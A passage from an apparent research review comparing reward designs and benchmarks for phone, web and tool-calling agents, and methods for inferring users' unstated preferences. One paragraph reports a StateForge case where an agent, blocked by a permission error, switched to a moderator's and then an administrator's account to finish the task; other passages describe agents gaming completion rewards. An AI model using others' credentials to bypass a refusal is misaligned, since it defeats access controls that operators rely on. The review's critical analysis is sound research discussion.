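where $\hat p$ is the share of the group that matched the reference, and $\lambda_0$ and $\kappa$ are settings that the developer chooses. With a positive $\kappa$, the updates are weakest when few samples match. The reasoning is that if an agent usually agrees with the annotator, its occasional departures are more likely to be real mistakes.

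This factor doesn't separate valid alternatives from errors, because it multiplies both by the same number. With the settings for the 4B model, two matches out of eight give $\lambda = 0.875$, so the alternatives and the errors in the example both go from −0.58 to −0.51. With the settings for the 8B model, $\lambda$ is already 1 at two matches, so neither value changes. The reasoning behind the factor can also fail. If an agent taps the search bar six times and opens the favourites list twice, the favourites list gets the full negative update.

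The published settings for the 3B and 7B models have almost no softening effect, because $\lambda$ never falls below 0.96 in a group of eight that contains both matches and mismatches.

### What the GUI-Libra experiments found

The full recipe raised the 8B model's success rate from 30.4% to 42.6% (14 more tasks out of 115) on AndroidWorld, which checks whether the device ends in the right state. On WebArena-Lite-v2, a set of locally hosted websites, the rate rose from 15.3% to 26.6%.

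These gains come from the whole recipe, including new written reasoning for the recorded steps and a version of SFT that gives extra weight to actions and screen coordinates. Tests on the 3B model separate some of the parts:

| Version of the 3B model | AndroidWorld success |
|---|---|
| Original model | 3.5% |
| After the modified SFT | 13.0% |
| After RL with neither remedy | 21.7% |
| After RL with a small drift penalty | 25.2% |
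| After RL with a penalty 50 times larger | 20.0% |

Training on the flawed reward added 8.7 points, and the small penalty added another 3.5, or four tasks. In a separate comparison on the 4B model, weakening the negative updates also gained four tasks on AndroidWorld. A four-task difference could easily be chance. On WebArena-Lite-v2, where Yang and colleagues averaged four runs because the results varied so much, the weaker updates raised the success rate from 22.2% to 24.4%.

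They also tried scaling every negative advantage by a constant factor on the 3B model. Factors of 0.75 and 0.9 gave 19.1% and 20.0% on AndroidWorld, compared with 25.2% for their adaptive method. They conclude that the factor should adapt to each screen. But the adaptive settings for this model leave nearly every update at full strength, so the result could equally mean that softening the updates does not help.

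A reward with such an obvious flaw may help so much partly because it teaches agents to tap the right place. When Yang and colleagues broke down the scores on recorded screens, they found that most of the improvement came from locating the right element, and less from choosing the right type of action. Once an agent has decided to press "Confirm", there is usually only one button to press, so a zero from matching is a much more reliable sign of a real error.

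They tested this simpler case by training models only to find a described element on a screenshot. Performance rose and levelled off without the drops they had seen on longer tasks. Scores on two separate tests had a correlation of about 0.98, even without the drift penalty. This fits their diagnosis that the trouble comes from long tasks with several valid actions, but both tests used recorded screens, so the result doesn't compare a recorded test with live use.

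For the longer tasks, the correlation between scores on recorded screens and live success was 0.89 with the penalty and 0.63 without it, measured at many points during the training of the 3B and 7B models. Without the penalty, the training reward kept rising while performance fell on both AndroidControl and AndroidWorld.

A developer who can't afford live tests should therefore keep the penalty, because it makes the score against the reference a better guide to which version to release. The correlations come from repeated checks on a few training runs, so they are less certain than the number of data points suggests. They also don't show that the penalised agents know more routes. Comparing two agents by their distance from the annotator's path works better when both stay close to it.

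### When the reference itself is wrong

The reference action can also be wrong. Yang and colleagues estimate that roughly 20% of the steps in AndroidControl have the wrong action type or coordinates. To build a cleaner test, they had a larger model compare each recorded action with the written instruction for that step, and kept 398 of 500 samples.

An agent that always acted correctly would score only about 80% on the original labels. Wrong labels do more harm in training than in evaluation because they give full reward to mistakes, so even a score of 1, which was supposed to always mean a valid action, becomes unreliable.

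Cleaning the data can also remove correct actions. For each recorded step in their training set, Yang and colleagues had a model predict the action ten times, and discarded the step if fewer than three predictions agreed with the annotator. This catches bad labels, but it would also discard a step where the annotator took a good route that the model rarely picks. Filtering improved the agent's scores, but the remaining data probably contains fewer unusual routes.

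### Agentic-DPO and its negative examples

Developers can also penalise valid alternatives without using a reward. Chen and Yuille (2026), in *Agentic-DPO*, train agents on pairs of actions using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred output relative to a rejected one. The preferred action is the expert's. To choose the rejected action, they sample four possible next actions from the agent in the same situation, drop any that are equivalent to the expert's, and take the most likely of the rest.

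The paper describes the rejected actions as plausible mistakes, but the method doesn't check whether they are. Two actions count as equivalent only if they use the same tool with the same arguments. If the expert finds a customer's account by name and ZIP code and the agent would have used an email address, the email lookup becomes a negative example even if it would have worked.

Correct actions are penalised more often when the negative example is the most likely sampled action that differs from the expert's. Suppose the expert used the search bar, but the favourites list would also have worked. The agent gives the search bar a probability of 69%, the favourites list 30% and a blank patch of screen 1%. In four samples, the favourites list will appear at least once, and so become the negative example, 76% of the time. The blank patch will become the negative example about 1% of the time.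 As an agent improves and makes fewer mistakes, more of its likely departures from the expert will be correct.

The theory behind the method excludes this problem by assuming that the expert has exactly one action in each state. Under that assumption, Chen and Yuille prove that a small training step moves the agent closer to the expert. They acknowledge that the proof would require further conditions if the expert's action in a given state could vary.

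Even so, Agentic-DPO performed well in the retail part of τ-bench, where an agent serves a simulated customer. A 9B model succeeded on 41.4% of tasks after Agentic-DPO, compared with 21.7% after SFT. SFT with the same data augmentation reached only 23.8%, so most of the gain came from the negative examples. GRPO reached 40.0%, but each training step took 13.6 times as long as an SFT step, while an Agentic-DPO step took 1.6 times as long.

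An agent that fails nearly four in five tasks has many real mistakes to unlearn and needs only one working route to complete each task, so losing a few good alternatives may barely lower its τ-bench score. The loss would matter more to a user who prefers one of those routes. Chen and Yuille also report a rise from 45.6% to 64.4% on the web benchmark Mind2Web, but it compares each step with a recording, so it can't detect lost alternatives.

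A developer could have another model check each rejected action before training on it. This would slow the method down, and the checker would make some mistakes, but it would distinguish the email lookup from a real error.

### Tests that accept several routes

The simplest way to fix a matching test is to list more than one valid action for each screen. MobileIAR, a dataset for inferring users' intentions, does this. Listing alternatives corrects the score for a single step, but someone has to think of them in advance, and the list does not provide the screens those actions would lead to.

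A task graph can accept more than one correct route. *ElderBench* (Zhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested phone agents on requests from 28 older adults, such as "The sound is too low, I cannot hear it." For 119 of the tasks, it recorded several people's routes and merged equivalent screens into the nodes of a graph, with the recorded actions as links. An agent succeeds if it follows links to the final node and then declares the task finished. It can switch from one person's route to another's wherever the two share a screen.

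Even so, an agent fails if it takes a good route that nobody recorded. Zhan and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why agents scored much lower on the graphs than on their 130 live tasks. The agent GUI-Owl-1.5 succeeded on 68.5% of the live tasks and 20.2% of the graph tasks. UI-Venus-1.5 scored 50.8% and 31.1%, so the ranking of the two agents also reversed. However, the live and graph tasks involve different apps, and the graph tasks include payments and travel bookings, so some of the gap may reflect harder tasks.

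In *SMAN-Bench*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) get many more routes by having software instead of people explore the apps. They draw on an existing collection of about 3.1 million screens from 49 apps, linked by some 20 million actions. The agent can move freely through this collection up to a step limit. They also include a single-path test, but argue that a high score on one path may only show that an agent shares the annotators' preferences.

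Their scoring depends on whether the agent meets the requirements in the instruction, not on which taps it makes. For "a 16GB+512GB MacBook Pro M4 in the Midnight version", the test checks the memory and storage, the model and the colour separately, and gives credit for each one the agent satisfies. If two agents both fail the task, the one that came closer can therefore score higher.

Typing is harder to handle, because no collection can hold the results of every possible search. Xu and colleagues provide a fixed set of search terms for each instruction and treat any other search as invalid. An agent that types "noodle soup" when the set contains only "noodles" would fail, even if its search could also have led to a suitable dinner.

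A live environment removes that limit because the app responds to whatever the agent does, but it also introduces new sources of error. Xu and colleagues point out that app updates and saved user settings can change scores between runs. Many live tests also rely on another model to judge whether the agent succeeded. In ElderBench, the judge model agreed with people on 93% of one agent's runs, leaving about nine disputed tasks out of 130. On Online-Mind2Web, which uses real websites, Yang and colleagues measured their 8B agent's success rate as 19.3% with one judge model and 36.7% with another.

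AndroidWorld checks the final state of the device with fixed rules instead of a judge model, so any route that leaves the device in the right state can pass. However, the developer has to define the right state in advance. That is easy for "order the green curry from this restaurant for Friday". But for "order dinner for Friday", a rule that looks for any Friday order would also pass a Sichuan dish for someone who can't eat chilli.

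## Should training reward the reference path, the outcome or both?

A check on the final state can also serve as a training reward. A developer using reinforcement learning can reward an agent for following the reference trajectory, for reaching the right result by any route, or for a mixture of the two. The most direct comparisons of these rewards come from agents that call software tools, where each step is a function call with named arguments instead of a tap on a screen. A program can run the call, check whether it works and inspect what it changed.

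### The same booking in two orders

*TIER* (Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for Japanese restaurants in San Diego rated above 4.2. An agent can fetch the list of restaurants, then filter it by cuisine and by rating in either order, and get the same result. We add a fourth call that books a table at the one restaurant left, so that the agent has something to change. Suppose the annotator filtered by cuisine first.

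ToolRL, which Qian and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a trajectory-matching reward based on how well the names and arguments of the agent's tool calls match the reference. A simplified version could give one point for each matching tool name and each matching argument. The reference has four tool names and six arguments, so a perfect match earns ten points. If the scorer compares calls position by position, the rating-first run matches only the first and last calls and earns four points. If the scorer pairs up calls to the same tool, the run earns eight, losing two points because each filter works on a different list from the one in the reference.

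The simplest outcome reward looks only at the final answer, so both orders earn full marks.

Fei, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *StateForge*, look at the database instead. They run a reference sequence of calls once, record what it changed, and use only that result as the target. Their reward is

$$R_{\text{goal}} = \frac{M}{N+U},$$

where $N$ is the number of changes the task requires, $M$ is the number the agent made correctly, and $U$ is the size of any changes nobody asked for. Both orders create the one required booking and nothing else, so both earn 1. Suppose the task had also required saving the restaurant as a favourite. An agent that made the booking, forgot the favourite and created an unwanted contact with a name and a phone number would earn $1/(2+2)$, or 0.25.

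TIER, short for Trajectory-Invariant Execution Rewards, checks the calls themselves without a reference. A run can earn ten points, which the method rescales to a maximum of 1:

- 1 point for output in a readable format
- up to 3 points for calling tools that exist, with the right parameter names and data types
- 1 point if every call runs without an error
- 5 points if the final answer is correct

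Both orders earn all ten points. A run that makes working calls but reaches the wrong answer earns five, so the model gets useful feedback before it first completes the task. The answer is worth half the points because, when it was worth less, models learned to make valid calls without answering correctly and then stopped improving.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvFactory*, mix the path and the outcome:

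$$R = \alpha R_{\text{traj}} + (1-\alpha) R_{\text{state}} - \gamma P_{\text{length}}.$$

$R_{\text{traj}}$ measures how well the calls match a reference, $R_{\text{state}}$ measures whether the final database is correct, and $P_{\text{length}}$ penalizes needlessly long runs. The weights $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are adjustable. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and the more lenient matching score of 0.8, the rating-first run gets a reward of 0.9. Both runs have four calls, so the length penalty is the same for each.

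| Reward | Cuisine first (reference) | Rating first |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, position by position | 1 | 0.4 |
| Matching, pairing calls to the same tool | 1 | 0.8 |
| Final answer only | 1 | 1 |
| StateForge | 1 | 1 |
| TIER | 1 | 1 |
| EnvFactory, equal weights and lenient matching | 1 | 0.9 |

The effect of the 0.1 reward gap depends on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose that, in a GRPO group of eight, two runs follow the reference order, three use the other order (rating first) and three fail and earn nothing. Under the mixture, the rating-first runs get an advantage of +0.68, so training encourages them. Now suppose the agent has mastered the task and all eight runs succeed, four in each order. GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, so the reference order gets an advantage of +1 and the rating-first order gets −1, and training steers the agent away from a valid order. With the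 state reward alone, every advantage would be zero.

A developer could prevent this by giving every successful run full reward and giving credit for matching the reference path only to failed runs. The agent would still get feedback on a failed attempt, but it would have no reason to prefer the annotator's order of steps over another that works.

### The TIER experiment

Kulkarni and colleagues built the benchmark DepthBench to compare rewards on tasks of different lengths. It has 163 hand-written tools and 1,710 requests, grouped by how many steps they need, from zero (no available tool can help) to six. The agent writes its whole chain of calls at once and refers to an earlier call's result by that call's number.

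The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 944 requests and tested it on the other 766, with no tool appearing in both sets. The model made eight attempts at each training request. They changed only the reward, keeping the model, optimiser and number of attempts the same. Their outcome-only reward checked the format and the final answer. They also trained versions of TIER with one check removed.

These are the percentages of test requests that each model answered correctly, by number of steps:

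| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 76.47 | 48.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Untrained, three examples in the prompt | 88.24 | 85.25 | 72.12 | 59.55 | 69.57 | 57.50 | 50.25 |
| Outcome only | 98.04 | 94.38 | 1.25 | 3.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ToolRL | 92.16 | 90.00 | 14.74 | 17.33 | 24.44 | 0 | 0 |
| TIER without the execution check | 98.04 | 95.21 | 14.74 | 20.00 | 22.22 | 0 | 0 |
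| TIER without the tool and parameter checks | 98.04 | 87.29 | 12.63 | 6.67 | 2.22 | 0 | 0 |
| Full TIER | 98.04 | 99.38 | 97.89 | 100 | 93.33 | 90.00 | 90.00 |

All the rewards work reasonably well for a single call. At two steps, the full TIER reward does far better than the others, and at five and six steps it is the only one that produces any correct answers.

The percentages for the longest tasks are less reliable than they look. Judging from the scores and the size of the test set, there seem to be only about ten requests at five steps and ten at six, so 90% means nine out of ten. The two-step comparison is much more reliable because it covers about 95 requests, of which TIER got 93 correct, ToolRL 14 and outcome-only training roughly one.

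TIER's advantage over outcome-only training also shrinks outside DepthBench. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used test of tool calling, the TIER model scored 68.9% and the outcome-only model 66.3%, compared with 64.3% before training. ToolRL scored 37.3%.

### Did ToolRL fail because it penalises valid alternatives?

Kulkarni and colleagues attribute the failure to rewarding matches to a reference path. They argue that long tasks have many valid solutions, and that ToolRL gives most of them a low reward and so pushes the model away from correct behaviour. GUI-Libra's analysis of phone agents showed that matching can do this, but Kulkarni and colleagues' results are poor evidence that it caused the failure here.

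An outcome-only reward never penalises a valid alternative to the reference path, yet it did worse than ToolRL at two, three and four steps. TIER without its execution check doesn't use a reference, and it scored almost the same as ToolRL at every depth above one. For example, both got about 14 of the 95 two-step requests right. A penalty for departing from a reference can't explain the low scores of that version of TIER, and whatever caused them could also have lowered ToolRL's.

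A two-step task also leaves little room for alternatives. If the second call needs the result of the first, the calls can run in only one order. The agent might still have a choice between equivalent tools, but such choices are unlikely to explain 81 failures out of 95.

The ToolRL model, which was trained to match references, also reproduced them less often than the TIER model, which was trained without them. NestFUL, another benchmark of chained calls, counts a run as correct only if it executes and matches the reference exactly. The TIER model succeeded on 68.4% of its tasks and the ToolRL model on 47.6%. If training had simply taught the ToolRL model to follow references too closely, it should at least have become good at matching them, so its weakness looks more like a failure to learn.

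ToolRL doesn't always collapse. In *PACT*, Du, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained the smaller Qwen3-4B with several methods on a different dataset. ToolRL averaged 26.6 over three tool-use benchmarks, up from 25.9 before training and slightly below the 26.9 of a standard GRPO baseline. That gain is small, but Kulkarni and colleagues saw performance drop sharply on BFCL.

A better explanation for the outcome-only result is that the model had almost no successes to learn from. The untrained Qwen3-8B got none of the multi-step requests right. If a model succeeds 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight attempts contain no success, and in those groups the answer part of the reward is the same for every attempt. TIER rewards the model for smaller improvements along the way: producing readable output, calling real tools correctly, getting the whole chain to run, and then getting the answer right.

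When Kulkarni and colleagues removed the tool and parameter checks but kept the execution check, the model learned to send most requests to a few tools that nearly always run, whether or not they answered the question. Without the execution check, the model could write plausible calls but rarely chained them correctly. ToolRL did about as badly, possibly because it also gives no separate credit for a chain that runs.

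This account is also unproven. Rerunning ToolRL with every valid order listed as a reference could test both explanations. If its scores jumped, the penalty on alternatives had been lowering them. A simpler check would be to split the existing results into requests with one valid order and requests with several, since the penalty should mainly hurt those with several.

The experiment shows which reward can train a model that almost never succeeds at first, but the ranking could be different for a model that already succeeds a third of the time. With three examples in the prompt, the untrained model got 72% of two-step requests right, so it could already chain calls and mostly needed to be shown how. A short round of SFT might have given the model some successes to learn from under every reward.

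### What references are good for

References are most useful on long tasks. StateForge's tasks average 69 tool calls. With 95% accuracy per call and no recovery from mistakes, an agent would finish about 3% of them. Around four-fifths of groups of eight attempts would then contain no success for an outcome reward to reinforce. Comparing each attempt with a reference shows where it went wrong. Partial credit for each database change also helps, but many tasks begin with a long series of lookups, which change nothing and so earn no credit.

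Xu and colleagues kept a matching term because of those lookups. If a user asks only for a restaurant's opening hours, the correct final database is the same as the starting one, so an agent that does nothing would get full marks from a state check. Fei and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving out tasks with no net change, but real users often ask questions like this.

Xu and colleagues tried five values of $\alpha$ on BFCL. Equal weights gave the best peak accuracy, 41.38%, and using either signal alone did worse. The result supports a mixture for their tasks, but it doesn't show that references are necessary. They did not try combining the state check with a check on the final answer, which could also catch an agent that never looked up the opening hours.

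References also make a good starting point for RL. With Xu and colleagues' data, RL alone raised Qwen3-4B's score on BFCL's multi-turn tasks from 33.5% to 41.4%, while SFT followed by RL raised it to 48.5%. For the 8B model on Tau2, the customer service benchmark, RL alone lowered the score from 32.3% to 29.1%, while SFT followed by RL raised it to 33.7%.

Copying can still harm a model if it goes on too long. Du and colleagues found that SFT on expert runs lowered Qwen3-4B's average score from 25.9 to 22.7. Their method, PACT, uses the same runs, but the agent makes its own attempts without seeing them. When PACT updates the model, it adds the expert's run to the context used to calculate how far to adjust the agent's own actions. It also adds a small SFT loss that fades during training, as the agent copies less of the expert's reasoning and the weight on the expert's tool calls falls from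 0.8 towards 0.2.

PACT averaged 35.8, compared with 32.7 for the best other method, and also came first with a 1.7B model. Its parts did less well separately. Adding the fading SFT loss to ordinary RL lowered the score on one benchmark from 31.6 to 30.2 and raised it on another from 18.8 to 19.4. The expert runs helped most when the method used them both as context for the updates and as examples to copy. These results are a good reason to collect references, but not to make similarity to them the final goal.

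*Guided by Trajectories* (Gong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) rewards the path without comparing it to a single reference. Its system, AutoTraj, trains agents to answer questions using web search and code. A language model repairs flawed runs, and a second model learns to score the repaired version above the original. During RL, a run with a wrong answer gets no reward, and a run with a right or partly right answer gets extra reward if the second model rates its path highly.

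Without the path score, the average over four benchmarks fell from 34.95 to 28.97. Most of that drop comes from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, where accuracy fell from 23.3% to 3.3%, or from seven problems to one. The average drop on the other three benchmarks was about 1.3 points. The path score probably helps, but it is hard to tell by how much.

A learned path score can also reflect its designers' preferences. Gong and colleagues sort runs into good and bad partly by looking for words that suggest hesitation, such as "maybe" and "recheck". This may teach an agent not to hesitate needlessly over arithmetic, but rechecking the date is useful when an agent is about to pay for dinner.

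Training on references is also cheaper, because a developer can compare an agent's output with a stored recording instead of building a simulated app or letting the agent book hundreds of real tables. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that TIER assumes practice is cheap, repeatable and safe. For many apps, recordings are all a developer has, and GUI-Libra's phone agents improved a good deal with a reward for matching the recorded actions and no live practice.

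However, simulated environments are getting easier to build. Xu and colleagues' system generates one, including its tools and database, using about 220,000 tokens, and succeeds 93% of the time. References also need maintenance. When a tool's parameters change, someone has to update every recording that uses it, whereas TIER reads the new specification.

Finally, the procedure may be part of the task. Suppose a company requires its agent to read an order back to the customer and get a "yes" before charging the card. If the customer would have agreed, an agent that skips the question leaves the same database as one that asks. A reward based on the final state would score both agents equally, while a reward based on a reference path that includes the question would favor the agent that asks.

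Even here, a full reference is often stricter than the rule. The company cares that confirmation comes before payment, but not whether the agent filtered by cuisine or rating. It would be better to check that one requirement on every run and leave the rest of the route open. Matching the whole reference makes sense when the procedure fixes every step, as it may in some regulated work, because a different route is then invalid even if it reaches the same result.

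### What outcome rewards miss

A final-answer reward gives full marks to an agent that books the right table but also cancels another reservation. StateForge's penalty for unrequested changes is an improvement because it catches the cancellation, but it can only catch changes that the simulated database records. If the agent reads private messages to find out what the user likes to eat, the database may show no unrequested change.

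Comparing the database before and after also misses anything the agent does and then undoes. In one StateForge task, the agent must remove a hotel's Wi-Fi listing and then restore it. An agent that skipped both steps would get the same score on that part of the task, because the steps cancel out. Temporary changes can matter in a live system, where a customer might see the hotel listed without Wi-Fi and book elsewhere.

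In another, more worrying StateForge example, the researchers took away the administrator rights of the user whose account the agent was using partway through a task. The agent tried to remove the Wi-Fi listing and got a permission error. It then tried a moderator's account, which also failed, and finally an administrator's account, which worked. Fei and colleagues present this as a successful recovery because the database ended up in the right state. In a real company, using a colleague's account to get around a refusal would be a serious breach. Fei and colleagues acknowledge that a matching state doesn't show that an action was authorised, and they leave limits on intermediate steps to future work.

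Rewarding completion alone can also make agents work endlessly. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ASTRA*, trained agents on questions that they had broken into smaller sub-tasks with known answers. The agent could use any sequence of calls to find those answers. If a task has $n$ sub-tasks and the agent solves $\hat n$ of them with $c$ calls, the share solved is $r = \hat n/n$ and the number solved per call is $p = \hat n/c$. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, their reward is

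$$\frac{2pr}{p+r} = \frac{2\hat n}{n+c}.$$

An agent that solves four sub-tasks in four calls earns 1. If it takes twelve calls, it earns 0.5.

When Tian and colleagues rewarded only the share of sub-tasks solved, the number of turns per run grew sharply until training collapsed. The agent kept making calls because an extra one might solve another sub-task and carried no penalty. When they rewarded only the number of sub-tasks solved per call, the agent made fewer and fewer calls, and training collapsed again. On that measure, an agent that solves one of four sub-tasks with one call and then gives up gets a perfect score. The reward that combines both measures gives this agent 0.4, and training with that reward remained stable.

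The combined reward can still penalise useful checks. If the agent makes a fifth call to check that the restaurant can cater for a nut allergy, and that check isn't one of the listed sub-tasks, its reward falls from 1 to 0.89. EnvFactory's length penalty could have a similar effect. A developer who wants to stop runaway behaviour without discouraging useful checks could penalise only calls beyond a reasonable limit.

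ASTRA also depends on its reference list of sub-tasks. An agent that finds the final answer by a clever route that skips two of them would lose credit, much as it would under matching for applying filters in a different order. The list is looser than a reference trajectory because it fixes the intermediate results but lets the agent choose its calls. Tian and colleagues believe this freedom explains why RL raised their 14B agent's score on BFCL's multi-turn tasks from 48.5% after SFT to 58.1%. They didn't train the same agent with a matching reward, so the gain shows that their method works but not that the freedom caused the improvement.

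### When to use each reward

Matching the reference path is the best choice when the agent has nowhere safe to practise, or when each step has only one correct action. It is also useful early in training, when the agent rarely completes a task. SFT is usually the simplest way to use references at that stage. If developers keep a matching reward during RL, they should phase it out as the agent improves, before it trains away valid alternatives.

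A final-state reward suits tasks that change records, such as bookings and refunds, if the agent already succeeds some of the time and the database captures the side effects that matter. For questions that change no records, the developer should check the answer instead. TIER's checks on each tool call are worth adding when the agent almost never succeeds at first and the tools have clear specifications. An agent can easily pass these checks without helping the user, so the reward for a correct answer needs to be much larger.

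Mixing a reference into the reward is most useful when part of the task leaves no record in the database and the developer can't reliably check the answer. Whatever the reward, required steps such as asking before payment need their own check. I expect a developer with a good simulator to do best with some SFT on varied recordings, then RL on the outcome with those extra checks, but none of these experiments compares all the rewards from the same starting model after SFT.

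An agent can't learn from any of these rewards which valid result a particular user wants. StateForge has one target state for each task, and Fei and colleagues leave tasks with several acceptable outcomes to future work. TIER accepts any route, but only if it leads to the expected answer. If a developer sets the green curry as the target for "order dinner for Friday", the agent will learn to order it for everyone.

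## How can an agent infer unstated wishes from what a user has done?

An agent might be able to infer which dinner a particular user wants from that user's past orders, but not from a reward. However, what someone has done is usually consistent with more than one wish.

*Identifying User Goals From UI Trajectories* (Berkovitch, Caduri et al., 2025) measured this by reversing the usual training task. People and models saw a recorded run and had to infer the instruction behind it. Someone who books a table at a sushi restaurant might have wanted that restaurant, any sushi, or anywhere to eat nearby. A guess matched the real instruction only if completing the guessed task would also complete the real one, and vice versa.

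On 50 Android recordings, two people's guesses at the user's instruction matched each other 94% of the time but matched the real instruction only 76% of the time. They mostly agreed about what the recordings showed but sometimes missed part of what the user had in mind. For example, if the instruction was to turn on Wi-Fi and it was already on, the recording shows only someone opening the Wi-Fi settings. The models of the time, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, matched the instruction in 44% to 59% of cases across phone and web recordings. Newer models read screens better, but no model can recover a wish from a recording that contains no evidence of it.

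### SmartAgent's three steps

SmartAgent tries to work out the wish from a single run. Zhang and colleagues call its procedure Chain-of-User-Thought:

1. **Navigate.** The user makes a vague request, such as asking for popular Beijing cuisine. The agent operates the app until it reaches a list of candidates, called the item pool.
2. **State the requirement.** A model looks at the actions so far and writes a sentence about what the user seems to need, such as Beijing cuisine for three or four people in the afternoon.
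3. **Judge each item.** The agent looks at each candidate's page and answers "Yes" or "No".

In one example, a user asks for flights from Hangzhou to Jinan. The agent taps "economy", the written requirement then includes economy class, and the agent recommends two of the three flights.

Training has two stages. In the first, the vision-language model Qwen-VL learns to navigate from screenshots, and an untuned copy writes the requirement. In the second, the tuned model learns to give the yes-or-no answers with the requirement as part of its input.

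The method is meant to infer the user's requirement from the navigation, but the agent does the navigating. A tap on "economy" would be evidence about the user if the user had made it, but if the agent tapped it because annotators usually did, "the user wants economy class" only restates the agent's own guess. The method makes more sense when the user starts a task by hand and the agent takes over partway.

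The training data, SmartSpot, comes from Meituan, a Chinese app for food, hotels, flights, cinema tickets and medicine. Zhang and colleagues report 144 episodes and over 1,400 steps, but the counts for the separate services add up to 122 episodes. Ten annotators picked two or three attributes for each service, such as cuisine or cabin class. For each combination of attributes, they wrote a vague instruction and a fuller requirement, then carried out the task as they usually would. The unstated wish was therefore a combination of attributes, and an episode includes no history from which an agent could learn a person's taste.

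Each step also has exactly one correct action. SmartAgent learns to navigate from golden trajectories, just like the agents its designers criticise.

### SmartAgent's results

An earlier version of the paper by Zhang and colleagues gives average scores across the services. SmartAgent's training started from SeeClick, a GUI model. The last column shows scores for a version trained in one go, without writing out the requirement as a separate step.

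| Measure | Qwen-VL | SeeClick | SmartAgent | SmartAgent, end to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right element | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Step success | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Requirement similarity | – | – | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Recommendation accuracy | – | – | 0.24 | 0.31 |

The 0.71 score measures how similar two sentences are in meaning. A sentence about an economy flight to Jinan is very similar to one about a first-class flight to Jinan, so a prediction can score high even if it gets the cabin class wrong. The score therefore doesn't show that 71% of users' requirements were predicted, which is how Zhang and colleagues interpret it.

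The recommendation score is hard to interpret because it is defined only as the accuracy of the predicted items. If each yes-or-no answer is scored separately, random guessing would get 50%, so 24% would be very poor. If every answer in an episode must be right, random guessing would get about 6% with four items, so 24% would be a modest success.

On either reading, the end-to-end version made better recommendations without writing out the requirement, even though writing it out is the central idea of Chain-of-User-Thought. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model may overfit to the requirements, or that mistakes in them carry over into the recommendations.

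When tested on the medicine service, where it had not been trained, SmartAgent found the right element only 4% of the time, but its requirement score rose to 0.77. An agent evidently doesn't need to navigate well to get a good requirement score. It could base its sentence about the user's requirement on the wording of the request, or on the annotator's earlier actions, which the dataset supplies at each step.

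These experiments vary whether the agent writes out a requirement and which services it has seen, but not how many routes it learns from. The harm that Zhang and colleagues attribute to golden trajectories therefore remains untested. A fair test would train one version of the agent on one route and another on several, with the same number of recordings for each, and compare their recommendations.

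### IFRAgent rewrites the request

*Quick on the Uptake* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes IFRAgent, a system that infers a user's unstated wishes from several of that person's past runs instead of the current one. IFRAgent works alongside an existing phone agent without changing its weights.

The system first goes through the user's recorded runs. For each one, GPT-4o writes down the procedure the user followed and adds to a list of the user's habits, such as a preference for spicy food or nearby restaurants. The system stores each procedure with a numerical representation of the instruction so that it can find similar requests later.

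Suppose the user now types "order dinner for Friday". IFRAgent does the following:

1. It searches for the most similar past instruction and retrieves that procedure, if the similarity is above a threshold.
2. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, adapts the procedure to the new request.
3. A fine-tuned copy of the same model rewrites both the request and the procedure to fit the list of habits. The request might become "order a spicy dish for Friday from a nearby restaurant".
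4. The phone agent receives the rewritten request and procedure along with the screenshot, and acts.

Only the rewriter is trained, using supervised fine-tuning to imitate GPT-4o's rewrites. All users share one rewriter, which avoids fine-tuning an agent for each user, an approach Wu and colleagues consider impractical.

MobileIAR is a dataset built to test IFRAgent. It contains 945 instructions in English or Chinese, which nine people recorded on their own phones. Groups of three annotators then listed every valid action at each step.

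The other 31 of the 40 users are synthetic. A language model invented a profile for each one, found the real person who behaved most similarly in each kind of app, and reused that person's runs with reworded instructions. This brought the total to 4,194 instructions. Raters gave a sample of the synthetic users an average of 4.3 out of 5 for consistency, but this score doesn't measure variety, and the behaviour of all 40 users comes from the same nine people.

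### Where IFRAgent's gains come from

MobileIAR scores each action on two measures. The success rate counts an action as correct if it is on the list of valid actions, while the intention alignment rate counts it only if it exactly matches what this user did. If the search bar, favourites list and map would all work and the user opened the favourites list, an agent that opens the map scores 1 for success and 0 for intention alignment.

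IFRAgent raised the success rate by an average of 8.26 percentage points and the alignment rate by 9.88 across ten phone agents and both language groups. One weak model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, gained more than 20 points in alignment. Excluding that model, the average gains are about 7.1 points in success and 8.5 in alignment.

Two scores allow a more interesting calculation. If the user's own action is always on the valid list, subtracting the alignment rate from the success rate gives the share of steps on which the agent did something valid that this user didn't do. Averaging the published results gives:

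| Agent's action | Without IFRAgent | With IFRAgent |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own choice | 27.9% | 37.8% |
| Another valid action | 5.4% | 3.8% |
| Invalid | 66.7% | 58.5% |

Most of the improvement came from taking fewer invalid actions. At most 1.6 points came from replacing a valid action with the one the user preferred. This makes sense, because an agent can learn how the app works, as well as what the user likes, from a procedure saved from an earlier run. The share of valid actions that matched the user's choice still rose from 84% to 91%, which suggests some personalisation.

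These small differences are sensitive to labelling errors, and MobileIAR has some. For English-speaking users, the agent OS-Atlas-7B-Pro had a higher alignment rate (40.61%) than success rate (39.81%), which would be impossible if the list of valid actions always included the user's own action. The annotators wrote the lists from scratch, so they probably left out some of the users' choices.

Wu and colleagues also compared IFRAgent with showing the agent one example procedure from the user's past runs. With OS-Atlas, the alignment rate was 41.90% with the example alone and 46.85% with IFRAgent. With GPT-4o, the rates were 40.09% and 41.53%, so a stronger model could get most of the benefit from the example alone.

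### One golden path per user

The alignment rate uses a separate golden path for each user, which is an improvement on a shared one because an annotator's taste no longer stands in for everyone's. But each user's standard is still a single run. Someone who opened the favourites list on Tuesday might use the search bar on Thursday and not care either way, and MobileIAR would count the search bar as a failure to align.

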